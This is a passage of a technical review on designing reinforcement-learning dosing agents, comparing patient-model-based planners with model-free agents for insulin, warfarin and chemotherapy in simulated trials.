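At the dose the patients had received, the wrong equations seemed nearly as accurate as the right ones. The error appeared only when the dose changed, which is when a dosing agent relies on the prediction. Maurel and colleagues could identify the right equations from the 100 virtual patients they used to fit the models, because each had received two different doses. A hospital that adopts a published model may have no such data. Berezowska and colleagues cite an analysis that found fewer than 7% of population models had been tested on data from outside the original study.

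### A best estimate or a full distribution

Suppose the drug in the infusion example becomes harmful above 12 mg/L. Before the blood test, the best estimate predicts a level of 10 mg/L at 50 mg/h. After the test, it predicts 10 mg/L at 37 mg/h. An agent that uses only the best estimate therefore treats the two situations as equally safe. But the full distributions give a 27% chance of exceeding 12 mg/L in the first case and about 3% in the second.

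Woodward (2026), in *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics*, raises the same objection in antibiotic dosing: a MAP estimate does not show how much better the data support it than any other value. He finds that researchers in this field have largely ignored the uncertainty of individual estimates. The target can also be uncertain, because doctors judge doses of some antibiotics by the ratio of exposure to the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing. Laboratories usually find that concentration by testing a series in which each concentration is double the last, so a reported 2 mg/L could be anything between about 1 and 2. The ratio would therefore be uncertain by a factor of two even if the patient's clearance were known exactly.

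To keep the whole distribution, software can represent a patient by many weighted parameter sets, often called particles. Each new measurement raises the weight of the sets that predicted it well. In the infusion example, a clearance of 4 L/h was about three-quarters as plausible as 5 L/h before the test and about 115 times as plausible after it. The software then simulates each dose with every parameter set and adds up the weights of the sets for which the simulation predicts harm.

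*Bayesian data assimilation and reinforcement learning for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, 2021) applied this to paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that lowers the number of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors grade the shortage from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). Patients with some shortage tend to survive longer, so Maier treated grade 0 as a sign that the dose was too weak. For one virtual patient starting a third round of treatment, the MAP estimate predicted that the standard dose would cause grade 2, which looks ideal, but the full distribution gave an 8% chance of grade 4.

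The two methods also gave different predictions for smaller doses. With a 30% cut, the MAP estimate predicted grade 0, meaning the treatment would be ineffective, but the distribution gave that outcome only a 15% chance. With a 15% cut, the distribution gave a 96% chance of grades 1 to 3, a 3% chance of grade 0 and a 1% chance of grade 4.

Part of the disagreement arises because the most probable parameters, which the MAP estimate uses, do not generally produce the most probable outcome when the equations connecting them are nonlinear. In another of Maier's simulations, with the related drug docetaxel, the MAP estimate predicted grade 3 when the most probable outcome was grade 4.

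An agent with a distribution can include the risks directly in its choice of dose. Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, chose the dose that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,P(\text{grade 0}) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,P(\text{grade 4})$$

so a life-threatening shortage counts twice as much as an ineffective dose. For the patient above, the 15% cut scores 1.7 percentage points. The standard dose scores at least 5.3 from its risk of grade 4 alone, and the 30% cut at least 5 from its risk of grade 0.

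Maier and colleagues compared this rule with MAP-based dosing in 1,000 virtual patients over six rounds of paclitaxel. Grade 4 became more common from round to round under MAP-based dosing, while both grade 0 and grade 4 became considerably rarer in the later rounds under the distribution-based rule. The MAP-based method scored its single prediction with a different formula, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using a distribution. A distribution over parameters also doesn't protect against wrong equations, since every candidate set of parameters is used in the same equations.

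### Learning the dynamics from data

The second approach is to train a flexible program, usually a neural network, to predict the next measurements from past measurements and doses, without specifying pharmacological equations. The program can capture effects that nobody wrote into an equation, but it also has to learn facts that pharmacologists take for granted.

A model can predict accurately at the doses patients received and still be wrong about other doses. Maurel and colleagues tested an earlier neural network on their virtual tacrolimus patients. Its error was 11.9% at the dose the patients had received but 60.4% at a different dose, because it had learned a response to the dose that was about four times too weak. A network can fit a patient's blood samples without learning the effect of the dose, because the samples already show how much drug is in the blood. When Maurel and colleagues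 gave the network the patients' features and trained it on pairs of visits at different doses, its error at a new dose fell to 15.9%.

They also built their own network, in which a change in dose alters the patient's internal state but not the learned dynamics, as in a PK model. Its error at a new dose was 13.2%, less than half that of Bayesian estimation with the wrong equations but more than the 9.9% with the right ones.

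The effect of the dose is even harder to learn from clinical records, because doctors adjust doses to patients. If people who eliminate a drug quickly receive more of it, their blood levels end up much like everyone else's, and the dose appears to do little. In simulations with doses assigned this way, one network from earlier research learned a dose effect about half its true size.

Maurel and colleagues then used records from 32 real transplant recipients to predict exposure at the next clinic visit. Their network, first trained on simulated patients and then adjusted on the other recipients, had a median error of 21.1%, compared with 24.5% for Bayesian estimation and 23.4% for assuming that exposure would not change, so its advantage is small. Nobody was given a dose based on these predictions.

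Building some physiology into the learning can also prevent such mistakes. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and gives each prediction a margin of error. Big insulin doses usually accompany big meals, so a model fitted to a few days of data without constraints could predict that insulin raises glucose. Cai and colleagues allowed only solutions in which more insulin lowers the predicted glucose and more carbohydrate raises it.

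One model-based agent learned from two days of data on each of ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, then chose their mealtime boluses for two more days. Time in range was 90.1%, compared with 85.9% for a standard dose calculator, even though the calculator used each patient's exact settings. Both received carbohydrate counts that were wrong by up to 30%. The patients spent no appreciable time below 70 mg/dL with either method.

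### Several networks instead of one

Neural networks tend to overfit small datasets, so they predict poorly far into the future. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the dose with the best predicted outcome, and may find one that looks good only because the network is wrong about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely copied remedy and tested it on simulated control tasks outside medicine. The method trains five networks, each on a different random resample of the same data. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the size of their disagreement shows how far to trust a prediction.

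Disagreement between the networks measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Sensor noise and randomness in the body cause *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects. Chua and colleagues account for this by having each network predict a range of next states instead of a single value. The planner then simulates many possible futures, drawing a random next state from one of the networks at each step. In one version, each simulated future uses the same network throughout. For dosing, each network would then represent one guess about how this patient's body works, much like one of Maier's particles.

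The agent in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* uses five echo state networks, each of which predicts glucose from the history of boluses and carbohydrates. These are recurrent networks with fixed, random internal connections, so the agent learns only the output weights, using linear regression. The random connections differ between networks, so their predictions differ in situations the training data doesn't cover. Each network predicts a single value rather than a distribution, so the ensemble captures only epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to limited knowledge).

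### Why disagreement makes the agent cautious

The agent has to turn five predictions into one score. It could average the predictions and compute the cost of the average, or compute the cost of each prediction and average the costs. The difference between the two is called the *risk margin*:

$$RM = \mathbb{E}[c(G)] - c(\mathbb{E}[G])$$

where $G$ is the predicted glucose and $c$ is the cost. The insulin agent's cost is close to zero at 112 mg/dL and rises on both sides, much faster for low glucose than for high.

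Suppose there are only two networks. They predict 60 and 160 mg/dL for a large dose, and 130 and 140 mg/dL for a small dose.

| Dose | Predictions (mg/dL) | Cost of the average prediction | Average cost of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 and 160 | 0.01 | 5.9 |
| Small | 130 and 140 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the agent averages the networks' predictions before computing the cost, it gets a glucose of 110 for the large dose and gives that dose. If it instead computes a cost for each prediction and then averages the costs, the dangerous low predicted by one network raises the large dose's average cost enough that the agent gives the small dose.

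This caution arises because the cost function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. The average of its values at two points is therefore never below its value at the midpoint. This is Jensen's inequality, and it means the risk margin can't be negative. If two doses have the same average prediction, the agent prefers the one on which the networks disagree less.

The cost formula is convex only up to about 313 mg/dL, although the paper describes it as convex. Above that level, disagreement between predictions slightly lowers the average cost. Predictions of 350 and 550 mg/dL have an average cost of 44.8, while a single prediction of 450 mg/dL has a cost of 45.2. The effect is tiny, but it means that the formula no longer penalises uncertainty at very high glucose.

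In one virtual adult, averaging the costs let the agent complete full days without an extreme glucose value much earlier in training. Once the networks had been trained on enough data, the two methods performed about equally well, as one would expect if the networks' predictions had become similar.

Designers can make the agent more cautious by giving bad outcomes extra weight. Cai and colleagues do this by using the logarithm of the average exponential of the cost instead of the plain average. If a dose has two equally likely outcomes with costs of 1 and 5, the plain average is 3, but their formula gives 4.3. They also multiply the penalty by up to five when glucose falls below its target.

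None of this helps when all the networks make the same mistake. Five networks trained on data from a person who never exercised may agree closely about how insulin acts during exercise and all be wrong. Chua and colleagues also warn that their networks' noise estimates can take arbitrary values in unfamiliar situations.

### How far ahead to plan

With a patient model and a cost, the agent can use model predictive control. The diabetes agent does the following every five minutes:

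1. It takes six candidate boluses: 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 times the person's basal rate.
2. For each one, all five networks predict glucose over the next four hours, assuming no further bolus.
3. It averages the costs and gives the bolus with the lowest average.
4. Five minutes later it discards the plan and starts again with the new information.

Replanning corrects many errors. If glucose rises faster than the networks predicted, the agent can give more insulin at the next step. Too much insulin is harder to correct, because the agent can't remove insulin it has already given.

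The four-hour horizon was too short. In three of the nine virtual patients, the agent gave too much insulin for the evening meal, and glucose fell too low in the early morning. The low came after the end of the plan, so the agent did not account for it when choosing the dose. A longer horizon would include it, but the paper cautions that this might lead to unsuitable doses during the day. One likely reason is that the agent does not know about meals until they happen, so a long daytime plan would leave out the next one.

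Long plans also make prediction less accurate and the search harder. Many models use each prediction as input for the next, so errors accumulate. If the agent could choose any of the six boluses at each of the 48 steps, there would be more than $10^{37}$ possible plans. The diabetes agent avoids this large search by varying only the first step. Chua and colleagues instead sample random plans, keep the best, and sample again near those.

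How far ahead an agent should plan depends on the drug and the decision. Cai and colleagues plan two hours ahead for a mealtime bolus and nine hours ahead for long-acting basal insulin, although they could not test the basal plan because their simulator has no model of long-acting insulin. They aim for 140 mg/dL at the end of the two hours, which leaves some room for insulin that is still working. In chemotherapy, Maier and colleagues use a distribution-based rule that covers only the next three-week round to save computing time, even though damage to neutrophils accumulates over several rounds.

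Panagiotou and colleagues describe two commercial controllers of this kind that people with diabetes already use. Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin to match. CamAPS FX uses model predictive control to change the infusion every 8 to 12 minutes. It starts from the person's weight and total daily insulin, then gradually adapts to their glucose patterns.

### Planning a dose or looking it up

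The diabetes agent computes 1,440 glucose values for every decision (six boluses × five networks × 48 steps), whereas a trained policy needs no search at the bedside. Maier and colleagues used reinforcement learning on virtual patients to build such a policy for paclitaxel, in the form of a decision tree that gives a dose for each combination of sex, age, initial neutrophil count and the grades observed so far. A doctor can inspect the whole tree before treatment begins. Planning at each visit requires software and trained staff in the clinic.

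The tree adapts to a patient only through the features it includes. Two people of the same sex, age group and initial count, with the same grades so far, receive the same dose, even if one only just reached grade 3 and the other almost reached grade 4. A planner that updates its patient model would use the actual counts and could give the two patients different doses. Maier and colleagues also tested a combination that recalculates the tree during treatment from the patient's updated parameters.

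Planning also keeps the treatment goal separate from the model of the patient's physiology. If a doctor decides that a frail patient should have a higher glucose target, the designer only has to change the planner's cost function, because insulin affects glucose in the same way whatever the target. A trained policy has learned to choose doses for the old target, so the designer would have to retrain it unless it was trained with the target as an input.

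## Why do many dosing agents do without a patient model?

Designers who leave out the patient model usually doubt that anyone can write one accurate enough. In *Reinforcement learning-based control of drug dosing*, Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad (2020) make this case for anaesthesia and chemotherapy. Intensive care patients often have several illnesses and receive sedatives, painkillers and heart drugs together, and pharmacologists do not fully understand how these drugs interact. Tumour growth is also hard to model because it depends on the immune response and a changing blood supply. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore favour reinforcement learning "mainly because this method does not require the model of the system".

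Diabetes researchers have similar complaints. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, the model predictive controllers in insulin pumps typically use equations too simple to capture how glucose behaves, and almost all of the more detailed simulators omit exercise, stress and illness. In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) used equations that include exercise, but they note that mental health, other drugs and changes in body weight are still missing.

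Pharmacologists also tend to settle a model's structure before they optimise the dose, so dosing results never change that structure. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* presents this as a weakness that reinforcement learning could avoid. It adds that an agent could use many measurements at once, including data from wearable devices, while a PK/PD model is often limited to the drug concentration and one effect.

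### Parameters that one patient's data cannot settle

Even good equations have to be fitted to the individual. Deng and colleagues tried this for six people with type 1 diabetes, using seven weeks of data from glucose sensors, insulin pumps, meal logs and heart-rate bands. Their equations have 14 parameters. They found that they could determine 12 of these from the data if they knew the other two, which were body weight and the insulin rate that keeps the person at a basal level. The dataset did not include weights, so they assumed everyone weighed 60 kg.

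Glucose readings alone can't separate two of the parameters, for example. One sets how much a unit of infused insulin raises the insulin level in the blood, and the other sets how strongly that insulin then acts on glucose. If the first is doubled and the second halved, the equations predict the same glucose curve for a person at rest.

This ambiguity does not affect dosing, because both versions predict the same glucose at every dose, but other ambiguities do. Suppose a person always takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and their glucose always returns to where it started. Those 10 grams might raise glucose by 20 mg/dL or by 40, with the unit of insulin lowering it by the same amount, and the records fit both possibilities. If the person then needs insulin to correct a high reading without eating, the dose under one possibility is twice the dose under the other.

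Modellers usually estimate a few parameters and leave the rest at population averages. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* describes a model fitted to five children with type 1 diabetes. The researchers estimated five parameters for each child but kept every exercise parameter at its average, so the model could not represent a child who responds unusually to exercise. In *Leveraging continuous glucose monitoring for personalized modeling of insulin-regulated glucose metabolism*, the researchers estimated only three or four parameters, even though their data included blood insulin measurements. According to *A Minimal Model Approach for Analyzing Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, it is hard to see how the many parameters of existing models could all be identified from a glucose sensor alone.

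This work also takes expertise. *GUIDE* (2026) notes that model-based insulin controllers typically need either manual tuning or system identification, which means fitting equations to a person's data.

### Chemotherapy for patients with unknown parameters

Cell populations can grow exponentially, so a small error in a growth rate can become a large error in the predicted number of cells. Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, tested whether an agent could dose well without knowing a patient's rates. Their model divides cells into a dividing population $P$ and a resting population $Q$:

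$$P' = (g - d - k_1 - s f)P + k_2 Q, \qquad Q' = k_1 P - (k_2 + m)Q$$

Dividing cells multiply at rate $g$ and die at rate $d$, and resting cells die at rate $m$. Cells start resting at rate $k_1$ and resume dividing at rate $k_2$. The drug has strength $s$ and kills only dividing cells, and its dose $f$ lies between 0 and 1. The same equations describe a tumour or healthy bone marrow, depending on the rates. With the marrow rates, changing one rate by 1% changes the number of cells after 21 days by 3.6% on average.

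The agent used a form of deep Q-learning and trained on a single virtual patient with average rates. Each day for 21 days, it chose one of 11 doses based on the day of treatment and the last ten daily marrow measurements. Eastman and colleagues then tested it, without retraining, on 600 virtual patients whose rates differed from the average by up to 15%, 20% or 25%. They scored each treatment as a percentage of the best possible score for that patient.

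They first compared the agent with a fixed schedule from *optimal control*, mathematical methods for calculating the best course of action from equations. Every patient received the same schedule, which was ideal for the average patient. Its average score fell from 94.1% to 90.2% and then 87.9% as the patients became more varied. The agent's average stayed within 1.2% of the best possible score, and its worst result was within 7.5%.

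In the second comparison, optimal control used the marrow measurements. Eastman and colleagues calculated ideal schedules for 1,000 other virtual patients at each level of variation, using each patient's exact rates. Each day, the controller found the patient in this group whose marrow history was most like the test patient's and copied that patient's dose for the day. Its median score was 0.3 percentage points above the agent's at 15% variation, but 7.7 points below at 20% and 6.0 below at 25%.

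These results show that an agent can adjust doses without estimating a patient's parameters, but they are weaker evidence for leaving out the model. The fixed schedule used no feedback. The second controller used feedback but did not estimate the patient's rates and replan, as a model predictive controller could.

The score also leaves out the tumour. It rewards surviving marrow cells and high doses, and the test patients differed only in their marrow rates. The agent therefore coped with differences in the drug's toxicity, which it could follow through daily measurements, but nobody tested whether it could cope with an unusually aggressive cancer.

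Tordesillas and Arbelaiz (2019), in *Personalized Cancer Chemotherapy Schedule*, prepared two deep reinforcement learning agents and an optimal-control schedule for a simulated tumour with a growth rate of 1.5 a day. At that rate, optimal control gave slightly better results than the agents. When the true rate was 1.55 a day, the agents still eliminated the tumour, but the fixed optimal-control schedule did not.

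All three agents failed at a growth rate of 1.6, although optimal control could find a successful schedule for rates up to 1.7 when it had the correct rate. The agents thus tolerated an error of about 3% in the growth rate but not one of 7%. At 1.6, a patient model with the correct rate would have been more useful than the agents' robustness. Tordesillas and Arbelaiz left a comparison with model predictive control for future work.

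### What a patient model contributes

Pharmacologists and control engineers reply that a model contains knowledge an agent would otherwise have to learn from patients. Cai and colleagues warn that purely data-driven methods can produce "embarrassing and unsafe decision situations" when the relationship they learn contradicts physiology.

With a patient model, software can also show why it recommends a dose. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* points out that a neural policy may recommend insulin without explaining how the glucose trend, the insulin still active, the meal or the patient's sensitivity affected the dose. In the earlier infusion example, the software cut the dose because it estimated a below-average clearance. If other tests suggested normal clearance, a pharmacist could question the blood sample before changing the infusion. The software could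 also state the level it expects at the next test, and staff could compare this with the result to detect a bad model.

These checks have limits. The wrong tacrolimus equations described earlier looked accurate until the dose changed, and a neural network that predicts glucose has no clearance parameter to inspect. A policy can also be readable without a patient model, like Maier and colleagues' decision tree for paclitaxel. Whether an agent's reasoning can be inspected therefore depends on the form of its model or policy, as well as on whether it makes predictions.

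### Physiology inside model-free agents

Fox and colleagues say their insulin agent can manage glucose "without requiring expert knowledge". *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs "no prior knowledge" of how the body handles glucose and insulin. Both agents learned in physiological simulators that experts built.

The propofol agent of Padmanabhan and colleagues also learned from a simulated patient. The simulation's equations describe how the drug moves through the blood, muscle and fat, and include the delay before it takes effect. The trained policy is a table of 400 values, one for each combination of 20 patient states and 20 infusion rates. None of these values is a pharmacological parameter, but the agent learned them from the equations' output. A warfarin agent trained on a PK/PD model depends on pharmacology in the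 same way.

A Q-learning agent trained in a simulator learns the best policy for the simulator's patient. Eastman and colleagues note that an agent making decisions in continuous time would learn the same schedule as optimal control if both used the same parameters. They trained 100 versions of their own agent while tuning it, and 36 reached the maximum score that optimal control had found. Model-free learning in a simulator is therefore another way of solving the simulator's equations, and any errors in those equations carry over into the policy.

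Designers add physiology in other ways too. Fox and colleagues build in much of the personalisation before the agent learns anything, by setting its largest dose at 43.2 times the patient's basal rate. If two patients have the same readings but one has twice the basal rate, the same network output gives that patient twice the insulin.

The agents in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* receive an estimate of active insulin that assumes each dose fades steadily to zero over four hours. A dose of 4 units counts as about 3 after one hour and 2 after two. Basu and colleagues use a decay rate for a similar purpose. *GUIDE* describes other agents whose rewards incorporate insulin pharmacokinetics. Daskalaki and colleagues list "limited a priori assumptions" as an advantage of their algorithm, but they also list its use of physiological parameters to set its starting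 point.

### An agent that learned from hospital records

An agent can learn from treatment records instead of using physiological equations. In *A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes*, Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues (2019) trained a Q-learning agent on ten years of records from 87 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The agent recommends one of six dose ranges of long-acting insulin at each visit, about every three months. The state consists of body mass index, physical activity, alcohol use and HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months.

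These variables give 306 possible states, so the agent has to estimate 1,836 values. Even if every patient had attended every quarterly visit for ten years, the records would hold fewer than two visits per value.

Without a model of physiology, an agent can recommend very different doses for similar patients. For active patients with moderately controlled glucose who drank little, the agent recommended 6 to 15 units if their body mass index was just under 25 and 20 to 30 units if it was just over 25. In one test case above that cutoff, the doctor had prescribed only 13 units. A pharmacological equation would normally change the dose gradually as body size increased.

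Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues report that the doctor's dose fell within the range the agent recommended in 53 of 60 test cases. At least two of those 53 were doses of 15 units, counted as within a range that the paper defines as stopping just below 15. Agreement with doctors doesn't show that the doctor's dose or the agent's was right, and nobody received a dose because the agent recommended it. The agent used no physiological equations, but it learned from doses chosen by doctors who knew how insulin works.

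The table orders several agents roughly from least to most built-in physiology. Deng and colleagues built an agent that receives only the last five glucose values, but they judged its doses using equations they had fitted to each patient.

| Agent | Source of experience | Other physiology supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues, insulin | Hospital records | None beyond the doctors' choices |
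| Deng and colleagues, insulin | Patient records and equations fitted to them | None in the agent's inputs |
| Eastman and colleagues, chemotherapy | Marrow equations with average rates | None in the agent's inputs |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, propofol | PK/PD equations for a typical patient | None in the agent's inputs |
| Fox and colleagues, insulin | UVA/Padova simulator | Dose range based on basal rate |
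| *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* | Data from the UVA/Padova simulator | Estimates of active insulin and carbohydrate |
| Daskalaki and colleagues, insulin | UVA/Padova simulator | Active insulin, used to set starting weights, and a hand-written dosing rule |

### Which arguments survive

The objection that equations leave out stress, illness and other drugs is a reason to learn from real patients, but not to train in a simulator that leaves out the same things. Even real records help only if the missing factor affects something the agent can observe.

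The argument from unknown parameters is stronger. A trained policy can respond to a patient's measurements without anyone estimating that patient's clearance or growth rate. So far, studies have shown this advantage only over fixed schedules and in virtual patients. A controller that updates its model and plans again might do as well.

Dosing without a patient model in the clinic can also save experts work, because nobody has to fit equations to each patient. Experts still have to build the simulator, choose the reward and set the range of doses, but they can do much of this once for many patients.

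Another argument for model-free learning is that it lets designers use complicated models. The agent only needs to try doses in a simulator and observe the results, so the simulator can include randomness or individual cells, which make optimal control impractical. In *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, Alizade and Hajipour (2026) trained an agent to give three drugs together in a PK/PD model of a tumour with eight states of drug resistance. In simulation, the agent reduced the tumour to about a millionth of its original size.

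Some cancer researchers now combine reinforcement learning with patient models. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* calls recent work on adapting cancer treatment "model-driven" because the agents learn their rules from mathematical tumour models. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* lists reliable simulators among the things such agents need before clinical use.

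## Which approach does better on the same simulated patients?

Few studies have run both approaches on the same virtual patients, and their results conflict on which is better. For warfarin, dosing with a PK/PD model worked better than deep Q-learning. In simulated chemotherapy, model-free agents tolerated errors that made a schedule calculated from equations fail. In type 1 diabetes, a planner with a learned patient model mostly outperformed deep Q-learning, but a stronger model-free agent kept glucose in range for longer than a model predictive controller.

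Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each method could learn about the patient. The method with more of this information usually did better, whether or not it used a patient model.

### A warfarin trial with 1,000 virtual patients

*Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* compares three dosing methods on the same 1,000 virtual patients. The patients come from a model of blood clotting with 53 components, including warfarin, vitamin K and the clotting factors. They differ in age, VKORC1 and CYP2C9 genotype, and how fast they produce clotting factors. Their intake of vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin, varies by about 10% from day to day. Doses and blood tests are 30 minutes late on average, and each INR reading has an error of about 10%.

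All three methods aimed for an INR of 2.5 and set a daily dose for 19 days:

- The regression method predicted a maintenance dose from the patient's age and genes, and gave that dose every day regardless of the INR.
- The deep Q-learning agent chose one of 58 doses each day from the patient's age, genes and latest INR.
- The PK/PD method refitted its equations every day to all of the patient's INR readings, starting from values typical of the patient's age and genes. It then planned the doses that would keep the predicted INR closest to 2.5.

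To prepare the methods, the researchers first simulated the kind of data that ordinary drug trials produce. They fitted the PK/PD model to drug concentrations from 60 patients after a single dose, INRs from 100 patients over three weeks, and final doses and INRs from 1,000 patients after eight weeks. The regression method used only the eight-week trial data. The Q-learning agent trained on patients simulated by the fitted PK/PD model.

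| Result in 1,000 virtual patients | Regression | Deep Q-learning | PK/PD model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final INR in range | 47.0% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Median time in range | 45% | 68% | 74% |
| Lowest time in range of any patient | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| Final INR above 4 | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0% |
| INR above the range at some point | 67.1% | 65.1% | 95.9% |
| Highest INR of any patient | 7.99 | 29.03 | 4.91 |

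The regression method did worst on most measures because it never used the INR. For example, it gave 4.5 mg a day to two 50-year-olds with the same genes. One ended the trial with an INR in range, while the other responded more strongly to warfarin and ended above the range.

The other two methods are harder to rank on safety. The PK/PD model pushed nearly every patient above the range, but never very far. The Q-learning agent kept about a third of patients from ever exceeding the range, but severely overdosed a few of the others.

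### How one patient reached an INR of 29

An INR of 29 means blood takes about 29 times as long as normal to clot in the laboratory test. A flaw in the agent's dosing rule at high INRs caused this result.

The rule was sensible at ordinary INRs. For a 50-year-old who needs a high dose because of their genes, the agent started with 21.5 mg, gave 12 mg at INRs between 2.1 and 2.7, and cut the dose to 3 mg when the INR was higher. But it raised the dose to 5 mg at INRs of 5.05 and above. For a 50-year-old whose genes increase sensitivity to warfarin, it did this from an INR of 4.3.

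The flaw arose in training, where the agent explored by sometimes giving a random dose. Warfarin can take up to ten days to show its full effect, so one large random dose changed the INR little before the usual doses resumed. High INRs were therefore rare in training. The network still returned a value for every dose at every INR, but its values at high INRs were based on almost no data, and they happened to be higher for 5 mg than for the smaller doses.

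This made no difference to patients whose INR stayed low, but a patient who responded unusually strongly could cross the threshold. The agent then gave more warfarin, the INR rose further, and at the next reading the rule set the dose at 5 mg again. Many people take 5 mg a day safely, but it is far too much for the most sensitive patients. The highest INR in the trial occurred on the last day, so that patient had not started to recover when the simulation ended.

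The researchers deliberately left safety stops out of this trial to expose such weaknesses. Their earlier simulated trials stopped treatment after three consecutive INRs above 5. In a clinic, a doctor would withhold the drug long before the INR reached 29. Even a simple rule to give no warfarin above an INR of 4 would probably have prevented the overdose.

### Why the PK/PD model overshot

The PK/PD model's error was milder but affected almost every patient. The model gave all three patients examined in detail a first dose of 30 mg, compared with 10 mg in the earlier three-week and eight-week trials.

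The researchers attribute the overshoot mainly to MAP estimates. Because the software used only the most probable parameters, it underestimated how strongly patients would respond early in treatment. Its equations were also simpler than the clotting model that generated the patients. The planner's cost function probably contributed too, because it penalised the squared distance from the target. An INR of 3.5 was penalised no more than an INR of 1.5, so the planner favoured large first doses that raised the INR quickly.

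These errors shrank as readings accumulated. By the last day, no patient had an INR above 3.90, and 97.8% were below 3.5. But the improvement was not steady. For the three patients, the model's day 2 predictions of the maintenance dose were closer to its final doses than its day 7 predictions were.

The Q-learning agent overshot for a different reason. It gave the same first dose to everyone with the same age and genes, and that dose had to be large enough for the people who respond least. It then cut the dose sharply for those who turned out to respond strongly.

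### Unequal information in the warfarin trial

The Q-learning agent learned from patients simulated by the PK/PD model, so it inherited that model's errors. The PK/PD software could correct some of these errors for each patient as new readings arrived, but the agent's dosing rule stayed fixed. The agent also received only the latest INR, so it could not distinguish a rising INR from a stable one. According to *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, an earlier warfarin agent improved when it received more than one recent INR.

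The result is therefore good evidence for using a patient's whole history and adapting to the individual, but much weaker evidence against model-free learning, because a recurrent model-free agent could use that history too.

The PK/PD method also had an advantage because its equations came from a published warfarin model, and the researchers used parts of the same model to simulate the effects of age and some gene variants in their virtual patients. Real patients might not match the equations so well.

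But daily testing helped the agent. Stable patients normally go at least a week between tests. The PK/PD software can plan doses for the days between tests, whereas the agent needs a new reading for each decision. Less frequent testing would probably have widened the gap.

The researchers expect deep reinforcement learning to do best when a patient's response fluctuates randomly over time, since the agent simply reacts to each reading. Their trial tested this only weakly, because vitamin K intake was the only part of the patients' physiology that changed from day to day, and it changed little.

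### Chemotherapy against a fixed schedule

In the chemotherapy comparison, Tordesillas and Arbelaiz tested two model-free agents against an optimal-control schedule. The agents had better information because they observed the simulated patient's condition before choosing each dose, every 0.3 days, whereas the schedule fixed every dose in advance. When the equations were exactly right, all three methods eliminated the tumour in about 15 days.

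Besides changing the tumour's growth rate, Tordesillas and Arbelaiz tested a wrong diagnosis by preparing every method for a tumour of size 0.7 and then treating tumours that started at other sizes. Both agents eliminated the tumour every time, while the fixed schedule failed at sizes of 3.5 and above. Unlike a fixed schedule, an agent can keep treating if the tumour is still there.

The failures of the fixed schedule are less serious than they sound. It failed only when the tumour started at five or more times its diagnosed size and above 1, the largest size a tumour can sustain in these equations. A tumour that starts at 3.5 therefore shrinks at first even without treatment.

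In a third test, random fluctuations affected the tumour's growth, and the agents left a smaller tumour on average at the end of treatment.

The safety rules also differed between the methods. The optimal-control calculation had to keep healthy cells and immune cells at or above 0.4, on a scale where both started at 1. The agents lost reward for going below that limit but could still do so. For the tests with larger tumours, Tordesillas and Arbelaiz report the effect on the tumour but not on healthy cells, so the agents may have succeeded partly by harming healthy cells more.

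Eastman and colleagues likewise found that learned chemotherapy schedules tolerated errors in a simulated patient's parameters better than schedules from optimal control.

### A planner and deep Q-learning for insulin

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* compared a model-based planner with a deep Q-network for insulin dosing. The planner used five neural networks to predict glucose and chose the bolus with the lowest predicted penalty. The deep Q-network had a recurrent layer to track the patient's history. Both methods received the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses, and the carbohydrate in each meal as the patient ate it.

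The researchers trained the two methods separately on each of nine virtual people. A full run covered 24 hours from 6 a.m. and included up to three meals and three snacks, with random sizes and times. A run ended early if glucose fell below 20 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL. The planner trained for 200 runs and the Q-network for 1,000. The researchers counted how many of the last 30 runs lasted the full day. They also ran a standard dose calculator that used each person's settings and needed no training.

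| Virtual person | Dose calculator | Deep Q-learning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 30.0% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Child 2 | 90.0% | 23.3% | 53.3% |
| Child 3 | 66.7% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| Adolescent 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adolescent 2 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Adolescent 3 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Adult 1 | 100% | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Adult 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult 3 | 96.7% | 16.7% | 100% |

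With a fifth of the training, the planner completed more days than deep Q-learning in five of the nine people, the same number in two and fewer in two. The difference in child 3 was only 9 days against 13 out of 30, which could easily be chance. Neither method beat the dose calculator, which completed an average of 82% of its days across the nine people, compared with 76% for the planner and 48% for deep Q-learning.

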